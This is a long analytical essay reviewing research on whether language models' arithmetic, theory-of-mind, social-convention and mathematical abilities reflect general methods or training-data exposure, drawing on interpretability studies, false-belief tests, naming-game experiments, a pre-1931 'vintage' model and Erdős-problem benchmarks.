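A model that had fully learned a general method should multiply by 23 about as well as by 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using the base model GPT-J, whose training text is public. They asked it to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number appeared in the training text. Then they compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth.

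With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared in the training text on the order of millions of times.

But common numbers differ from rare ones in other ways. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common and also easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have eliminated such confounders, and they make no causal claim. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, neither of which is round, but 24 has more small factors. The gap between common and rare numbers also disappeared on a task with a very simple rule. Given eight examples, GPT-J converted decades into years almost perfectly for all numbers, a task that only requires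 writing a zero at the end.

Razeghi and colleagues present their result as a reply to the search of GPT-3's training text. They argue that even if a model has never seen a particular sum, its accuracy may depend on how often it saw the numbers in it. This is a fair objection to inferring from the search that GPT-3 had learned to add in general. It is weaker evidence of memorized answers, because a model could also add common numbers better if it had learned more about each of them.

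### Uncommon rules

Another way to test for a general method is to change the rules slightly. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 27 + 34 is 62. The procedure is otherwise the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in five bases, with these results in percent:

| Base | Plain prompt | Told to think step by step | Step by step, with 16 worked examples |
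|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly understood base 9, since it could name the next number 90% of the time. Of the unusual bases, it did best in 8 and 16, which programmers use, although 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. This pattern and the effect of longer numbers both suggest that its ability depended on the training data. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, but only 14.6% in base 9.

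The objection has a harder time explaining the last column of the table, where sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's step-by-step score in base 9. A model that knew only the facts of base-10 addition could not have used the examples so well. GPT-4 apparently had a procedure that it could adapt, but it adapted it unreliably without worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

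McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that such effects follow from next-token prediction, which should make models more accurate when the task is common or the correct answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely string of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same.

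Later models have narrowed these gaps. In 2024 McCoy and his colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out long working before it answers, and found that it had improved most on rare versions of common tasks. However, it still did better, and needed less working, when the task or the answer was common. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses Wu and colleagues' prompt, includes a transcript of a model adding 66 and 50 in base 7. The model adds column by column, gets the right answer, 146, and checks it by converting everything to base 10. One transcript can't show how accurate the model is overall, but it does show how writing out the steps lets a model apply a rule it has rarely practised.

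### Inside the calculation

A model that doesn't write out its working has to do the sum inside the network before it produces the answer. It also can't directly follow the school method, which starts with the units and carries leftwards, because it writes the leading digit first, or the whole answer at once if the answer is a single token.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network out of features, units that respond to recognizable things such as "a number that ends in 6", and traced how these features affected one another. They found two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95,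 the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text in which people explain addition this way, but it had done the sum by a different method, which it had also acquired in training.

The last-digit features were also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a citation of a scientific journal, where adding the volume number to the year the journal began gives the year of publication. Citations can therefore implicitly train a model to add, much as invoices and budgets can.

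Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more mathematical account based on GPT-J and two other open models. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles, returning to the start every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On a circle that repeats every T steps, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which a network can do by combining sines and cosines:

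cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

On the circle of 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the two numbers sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. If the network reads the larger circle only roughly, it gets the approximate size of the sum, and the smaller circle supplies the last digit. This is close to what the Anthropic researchers found in Claude. Bolton and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that the helix plays a causal part in performing addition.

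The circles seem to come from ordinary pretraining. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) compares a pretrained model with one that learned addition from scratch. The model trained from scratch developed only the slow waves, which track size, and was less accurate. It improved when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's representations of numbers. The pretrained model had therefore learned something useful for addition from text that merely mentions numbers, which the other model had not learned from practicing sums alone.

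Other researchers describe a less orderly process. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama models, and found a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raises the probability of the answers that fit. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), by Bie, Dick and colleagues, summarizes this as several independent, flawed mechanisms that each help promote the correct answer. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) starts from the expectation that a model that adds well has learned general rules, but reports that the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had not. These accounts may be compatible with the helix, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 could be taking its input from one of the helix's circles.

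Models' mistakes give some independent support to the idea that they compute different properties of an answer separately. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models nearly 17,000 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. A circle that repeats every two steps could explain this, because it would distinguish odd from even without identifying the digit. But the Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect, possibly because they were too inaccurate for it to appear.

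Parts of these methods do appear in text, because people estimate totals, check last digits and know that two odd numbers have an even sum. But schools don't teach addition by turning angles, and there is no sign that the models copied the combined method from a description. The training text supplied sums, citations and tables, and adjusting the weights to predict them produced a way of calculating. The objectors therefore have a good case that the data taught the models to add, but so do those who call the ability emergent when they argue that nobody, including the people who wrote the data, specified how the network does it.

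### Tracing answers to documents

Written working is different, because a model can follow a procedure on the page much as people do. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) investigated where such working comes from. They used influence functions, a data attribution method that estimates how much more or less likely a model's answer would become if a given document counted slightly more in training. They applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text.

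"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" compares the training documents that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions with those that most influenced its answers to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, these documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For the mathematical questions, they usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence the answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. Many of them showed how to solve such a problem, with a formula or code.

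This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned procedures from text instead of memorizing answers. It supports the broader forms of the training-data objection and counts against test leakage as the explanation. But the search covered only a small sample of the pretraining text, so it may have missed documents that contained the answers. Influence functions also only approximate the effect of retraining without a document.

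### Calculation without tools

Short additions are no longer difficult for base models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracy between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions for four base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and no extra training on arithmetic.

Models still make mistakes with longer numbers. Bie and colleagues, all at Google, asked several leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and made mistakes only when it didn't write one or copied the result incorrectly.

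Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. One was lining up the wrong digits. The other was carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. The misalignments often depended on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

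Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors looked largely random and independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 19 of them. A model that misjudged 1% of close carries would get only about 83% of such sums right, even if it made no other mistakes. These errors, like GPT-3's failures to carry a 1, suggest a general method applied imperfectly.

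The amount of written working matters even more for multiplication and division. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models at different reasoning settings, which control how much they write before answering, and checks the first 15 significant digits of each answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model and setting | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
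|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5, maximal reasoning | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, maximal reasoning | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal reasoning | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 |

These models also date from 2025, and their successors may do better. GPT-5 improved by writing more, with the same weights, so its low scores at the minimal setting don't mean that it lacked a method for long multiplication. But its post-training had rewarded correct solutions, so its high scores are not evidence of what a model can learn from predicting text alone.

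## Theory of mind and social conventions

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. Researchers can't specify the correct method for doing this, or count examples of it in a training text, as easily as they can for arithmetic. Psychologists test the ability in young children with short stories, and a well-known 2023 claim that it had emerged in language models was based on such stories.

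### A bag of popcorn

In one story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. A three-year-old who is asked what Sam believes is in the bag will often say popcorn, because that is what it contains, but the right answer is chocolate. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, because the child has to attribute to Sam a belief that the child knows is false. In another common version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back to look for it.

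*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reports several models' results on 40 such tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and the second solved 70%, about the level of a six-year-old. Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, suggested that theory of mind had arisen as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

He then made the test much harder in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (PNAS, 2024). Each of the 40 tasks now had eight stories. One was the false-belief story, and three were controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam opens the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her to ignore the label and she believes him. The other four repeated these stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each story, the model had to complete one sentence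 about what was really in the bag and another about what Sam believed. It solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Revised tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, third version (davinci-003) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

Smaller models solved none of Kosinski's false-belief tasks. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 one of the stories a sentence at a time. In it, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". At first, GPT-4 continued the story as if Sam knew the bag held popcorn. Its completions shifted towards chocolate once the story mentioned the label, and settled firmly on chocolate once the story said that Sam hadn't looked inside.

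Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on tasks about containers and tasks about moved objects, and took it as a sign of a single underlying ability. That is weak evidence, because most of the 11 models scored zero or close to it on both. GPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks but only 60% of the moved-object tasks.

### Small changes to the story

The controls were partly an answer to critics of the first version. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed Kosinski's stories in ways that should change the answer. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first study, still continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 95% of the time. In another, the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself. The model gave 99% probability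 to the answer that Mark thinks the cat is still in the basket.

The failures were less uniform than these figures suggest. When the transparent-bag story went on to say that Sam was delighted and loved eating what she had found, the model correctly favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an extra space in his prompt.

He argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply. But the arithmetic errors described earlier show that a model can have a general method and apply it badly, so failure on a harder case isn't by itself evidence that the model memorized the answers.

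In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested models more widely, on six theory-of-mind tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. The models showed some ability, but the researchers judged it "far from being robust". They warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes or from psychological tests designed for people.

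Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures can't show how often a model succeeds. He added that a model might fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. His best answer is the controls, one of which closely resembles one of Ullman's alterations, in which a friend tells Sam to ignore the label. GPT-3.5 had answered "chocolate" in Ullman's version with 97% probability, while GPT-4 answered "popcorn" in Kosinski's 99.6% of the time. None of the controls used a transparent container.

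Both sides had assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, as he had found, but the 757 people who took the same test also failed on half of them. Strachan and colleagues point out that a respondent could answer wrongly by sticking to a familiar script or by overlooking a physical fact such as transparency. Failing an altered story is therefore poor evidence that a model has no theory of mind, unless we are willing to say the same of the people who failed.

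The main part of their study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 250 people on five kinds of test. For the four kinds whose stories were already public, the team wrote new stories with the same logic but different content. All three models were nearly perfect on both the old and new false-belief stories. GPT-4 also beat the human participants at recognizing irony, taking hints and explaining why characters in strange stories say what they do.

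GPT-4 did worse than people at spotting a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, just after Jill has put them up. GPT-4 recognized the insult, but when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it got every story right. They attribute its caution to measures that OpenAI had taken to stop its models from making things up. Llama 2 did better than people on the original questions, but it always found an offensive remark, even in stories without one, and it didn't distinguish stories that implied the speaker knew from stories that left the matter open. Much of its high score came from its tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

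### Two ways to have read about false beliefs

Psychologists have been publishing false-belief stories since the 1980s, along with the right answers and long explanations of why they are right. A model trained on these articles could have learned that, in a story about a moved object, the character looks in the old place. If it passes by using that rule, its score doesn't measure theory of mind, because the rule ignores what the character saw. The rule also gives the wrong answer when the character watches the move. The results for the third version of GPT-3 fit this explanation fairly well. It passed 60% of the revised tasks when they included only false-belief stories and their reversals, and 20% when they also included the controls.

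But a model has also been trained on a great many ordinary stories in which the next words depend on what somebody believes. Suppose a woman in a novel burns a letter while her husband is out, and a later sentence begins "He went upstairs to fetch the". The letter no longer exists, so a model that keeps track of what the husband knows can predict "letter" better than one that keeps track only of the facts. Keeping track of beliefs therefore lowers the loss. This implicit supervision would explain the ability without discrediting it, because the model would be right about Sam as a result of having learned how beliefs depend on what people see and hear.

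Kosinski accepts the second explanation. He writes that previous exposure to somewhat similar tasks is "inevitable and central to our argument", and that he never meant that theory of mind would appear at random. He argues that language is full of characters with mistaken beliefs, and that children also seem to learn about other minds partly from stories. An objector who says that fiction taught the models theory of mind therefore agrees with him about the cause and disputes only the word "spontaneously".

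He overstates the case elsewhere. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), he says that to predict what people write, a model "must model these processes", meaning reasoning, personality and emotion. Like the argument for GPT-2, this claim holds at most for a perfect predictor. A real model can eliminate much of its prediction error with shortcuts, such as predicting that characters will repeat what they have just read on a label.

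The evidence counts against some versions of the first explanation. Kosinski's assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training text ended by that September, so pretraining is unlikely to have included them. Strachan and colleagues also used new stories, which the models are unlikely to have seen word for word. Neither study rules out training on similar exercises, and this is especially hard to rule out for GPT-4 because it had been through post-training. The version that solved 75% of the tasks came out in June 2023, four months after Kosinski's first paper and Ullman's reply.

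In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, because the models improved so suddenly. They offer no direct evidence. They suggest that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for example when the container is transparent. But the people in Strachan and colleagues' study also made mistakes of this sort, and nobody had trained them on the test. Pang and colleagues' better proposal is to test models on stories with a radically different structure, not just different names and objects.

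Training seems to have mattered more than size. The second and third versions of GPT-3 both have an estimated 175 billion parameters, but the second solved 5% of the revised tasks and the third solved 20%. A review, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), cites a study in which instruction-tuned models could outperform children aged seven to ten. The researchers who ran that study suggested that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, which requires some attention to what the other person wants. If they are right, some of the models' success came from post-training that never mentioned false beliefs.

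### What the tests measure

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. A model could have one in the sense that it attributes the same beliefs to people as we would, or in the stricter sense that it also reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. They compare the first standard to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about whether it recognizes itself or whether the test works for children.

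Most of the favourable studies, they argue, show that models give the same answers as people, while most of the unfavourable ones are trying to show that models compute those answers differently. Both can be right, and the distinction is a useful way to sort the literature. But it is difficult to test whether models compute answers as people do, because psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others are thinking. Some hold that we reason from a theory of how beliefs cause actions, some that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and some that we go by surface cues. A model that computes its answers differently may also still have an ability that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can add 36 and 59, although it uses a method that schools don't teach.

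Strachan and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference between people and language models. People find the popcorn story hard because they must set aside what they themselves know. A language model has no body or point of view in the scene, so it may have nothing to set aside. A story that is hard for a four-year-old may therefore test little more than reading comprehension in a model.

More recently, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote harder questions by hand for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. These new questions were about nested states of mind, such as what I think that you believe that she knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them on questions with six levels of nesting. Flan-PaLM, a Google model tuned on instructions, came close to the adult level overall. By contrast, Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study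 in which models did worse with each added level.

These models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that stronger commercial models are improving steadily and score at or sometimes above the human average on standardized tests. Good scores have also become less informative. Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations have been online with their answers since 2023, so they may be in the training data of any model trained since then. Ullman anticipated this and apologized to future researchers in a footnote. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call "training away," in which companies keep using new test items to update their models, which then look more sophisticated although the underlying computation hasn't changed.

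### The naming game

The same dispute has arisen over groups of models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 to 200 copies of a model play the naming game, which researchers use to study how a community settles on a word without anyone deciding it. In each round, two copies are paired at random and each chooses from a list of options, such as the letters F and J. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same one and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy sees its own past rounds and score. The prompt mentions only a "Player 2" and gives no hint of a larger group.

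The groups came to agree on a single option, whether they were made up of Llama models or Claude 3.5. Ashery and colleagues use "emergent" in a different sense from Kosinski, to mean coordination across a whole population that arises from local interactions without a central authority.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections. The first is that the program running the game drops a player's other words after a match, which makes further matches on the same word more likely whatever the model does. The second is that published research on coordination games is probably in the models' training text, so the models may be reproducing its findings.

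Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it reminded them of anything in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many, but fewer, predicted the eventual agreement. In the answer Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 recognized a coordination game but did not identify it as the naming game.

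In their questions, Barrie and Törnberg invited the models to look for a precedent, which the game's own prompt doesn't do. A model that can name a theory when asked may not use it when playing. In their abstract, they nevertheless say that leakage explains the results better, a stronger claim than the equivalence in their title.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report asking the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. They take this as a strong sign that the models weren't relying on the literature, which mostly concerns populations. It is a weak sign, because the prompt had told the models that they had one partner. The answers are still useful, because a copy of a model that thought the game had only two players couldn't have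 been steering the group towards a known result.

They also argue that the strategy the models recommend would prevent general agreement. Suppose A and B match on F while C and D match on J. If all four then stick to their first success, as GPT-4.1 said rational players would, A and C will fail to match whenever they meet, and the group will stay divided. Agreement can spread only if some players give up a word that has worked for them.

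### Whether the two explanations predict the same results

Barrie and Törnberg are largely right that different explanations of the agreement are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observations. Earlier researchers showed that agents following a few simple rules reach agreement in the naming game, so a player needs only some tendency to repeat what works and to change when it fails. A language model could have picked up that tendency from papers on game theory or from ordinary text, or could work it out from the payoffs in the prompt, and the agreement would look the same in each case.

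The other results are harder to explain this way. Ashery and colleagues found that small groups of players who always chose a different option could overturn an established convention. If the models were carrying out the strategy they had recommended, they should have kept to the convention. An objector can answer that the literature also includes advice to adapt to one's partners and descriptions of such tipping points in groups of people. That saves the explanation, but the same literature would then account for both keeping a convention and abandoning it.

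Even when single copies of a model showed no initial preference, groups settled on some options more often than on others, and this bias varied in strength and direction between models. Theories of the game treat the options as interchangeable, so recalling those theories would give a model no reason to prefer F to J. With one Llama 3.1 model, whole groups that had agreed on a weaker option abandoned it for a stronger one, although nobody was pushing them to. If the models had relied on knowledge that agreement is stable, the groups should have kept the weaker option. Emergence and leakage are therefore different explanations of these results, as long as "leakage" means recall of published findings. The training text could still have caused the bias in a broader way, for instance by influencing how a model continues a list of past choices.

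Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage can spoil other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and the way people usually play is well known. When the team informally asked models about the game in 2024, most of the answers cited the existing literature as the basis for the models' choices. The team chose a game with interchangeable options partly for this reason.

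Human subjects can know the literature too. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts, which they call a human form of data leakage. For models, they suggest inventing a game that no training text could contain, but it would also have to be informative about human behaviour. Disguising a familiar game with strange symbols probably wouldn't stop a model from recognizing its structure. Without such a new game, they see no solution except strict control over the training data. An experiment like those on translation would provide that control. Researchers would train a model without the literature on coordination games and test whether groups of its copies still reach agreements and still abandon them.

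## Answers that postdate the training text

It is very hard to show that a large training text doesn't contain an answer, but easier to choose a question whose answer nobody had written down when the text was compiled. Some researchers have trained a model only on old documents and tested it on something invented later. Others have given current models unsolved mathematical problems.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

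In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings, all from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright. They call models trained only on old text like this "vintage".

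One test of where talkie's knowledge ends measured how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The measure was a version of the loss, in bits per byte of text. The loss was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The researchers also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. On average, the twin did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge. The two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and numeracy, so talkie seems to have learned nearly as much about numbers from old print as its twin did from the web.

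Scanning errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. Software converted the printed pages to text, and it makes many mistakes with old type. In a controlled experiment, models trained on the output of standard scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin's lead therefore overstates how much modern subject matter contributes.

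### Writing Python from examples

The Python programming language dates from 1991, so talkie's training text should contain none of it. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn it in context, from examples in the prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of problems that each give the start of a Python function and an English description of what it should do. The examples were other Python functions, chosen at random. They tested pairs of vintage and modern models trained with increasing amounts of computation.

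Each model had 100 attempts at a problem and got credit if any of them worked. This is a generous rule. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^100,

which is 63% when p is only 1%. That makes the rule good for detecting a faint ability and bad for judging a reliable one. Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

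The most interesting success was a function called decode_shift. The prompt contained its counterpart, encode_shift, which moves every letter five places along the alphabet. It numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, and takes the remainder after division by 26, so "w" (22) becomes 27, which leaves 1, or "b". The vintage model had to write the function that reverses this, and it did so by repeating the line of code with a minus sign instead of a plus before the 5. For "b", that gives 1 − 5 = −4, which Python's remainder operation turns into 22, or "w".

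Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the right version could also have come up by chance, because the line has only two plus signs and one minus sign. A model might usually copy the line unchanged but flip one of the three signs at random in one attempt out of 20 (an invented rate). It would then have an 81% chance of getting the right version at least once in 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts were right would help to settle the matter, but Levine and colleagues do not report this.

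The models can do little programming. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. Models can learn to copy with small changes from ordinary text, as the work on induction heads and parallel structures showed, and people wrote about sums and ciphers long before 1931. An objector can therefore say that the old text taught the model everything except the notation. But an objector who says this gives up the strictest view of in-context learning, that a model can only recognize kinds of document it met in training, because no kind of document in talkie's training text looked like a Python program. A larger vintage model that wrote ten-line programs with nothing similar in the prompt would be much harder for objectors to explain.

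### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues' own results show that some later information gets into vintage models, so it is too strong to call them "contamination-free by construction", as they do. An earlier, seven-billion-parameter version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and about his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

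Such facts can get into the training text through a misdated modern document or an old book with a later introduction or footnotes. The researchers filtered the text with a program that looked for telltale runs of words, but it missed some of them. They are working on better filters. Newer scanning software would fix many of the misread letters, but they found that it also tends to insert modern facts.

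These leaks probably matter little for the Python test, since the introduction to a Victorian novel is an unlikely place to find code. They would matter much more for another test that Levine and colleagues have in mind, whether a vintage model could arrive at a later invention or discovery by itself. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single stray footnote could reveal the idea, and outsiders can't yet search for such footnotes because the team has published the model but not its training text. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that Nick Levine has said they will try to share the text or at least the scripts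 for rebuilding it.

The chat version of talkie is a worse test subject than the base model because modern models helped train it. The team first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books, then used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, the seven-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a modern web article. But the chat version did not pick up everything modern. When Willison asked it for an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that one "was generated in 1860".

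In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. They estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. The largest vintage model they knew of was talkie, and others include Ranke-4B, Machina Mirabilis and Mr. Chatterbox. According to Willison, the maker of Mr. Chatterbox also had to use modern models to produce practice conversations.

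### Erdős problems

Talkie is too weak to show how far the best models can go beyond their training text. To test those models, researchers have turned to unsolved mathematics, especially the problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on a website, which listed 1,217 in September 2026.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers, so a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it did not show whether GPT-5 could have produced a proof.

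Bloom later worked with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organization, on a more careful test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they criticize most announcements of AI mathematics because companies report successes but not failures, and seldom say what they spent or how much people helped. They therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than it was for the obscure problems of 2025.

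A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours per problem. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied settings, which raised the total to five. The table covers all attempts, including the main run.

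| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computation, most of it spent on failed attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures also failed. The scores may still understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derived a known result that Lean's library lacked.

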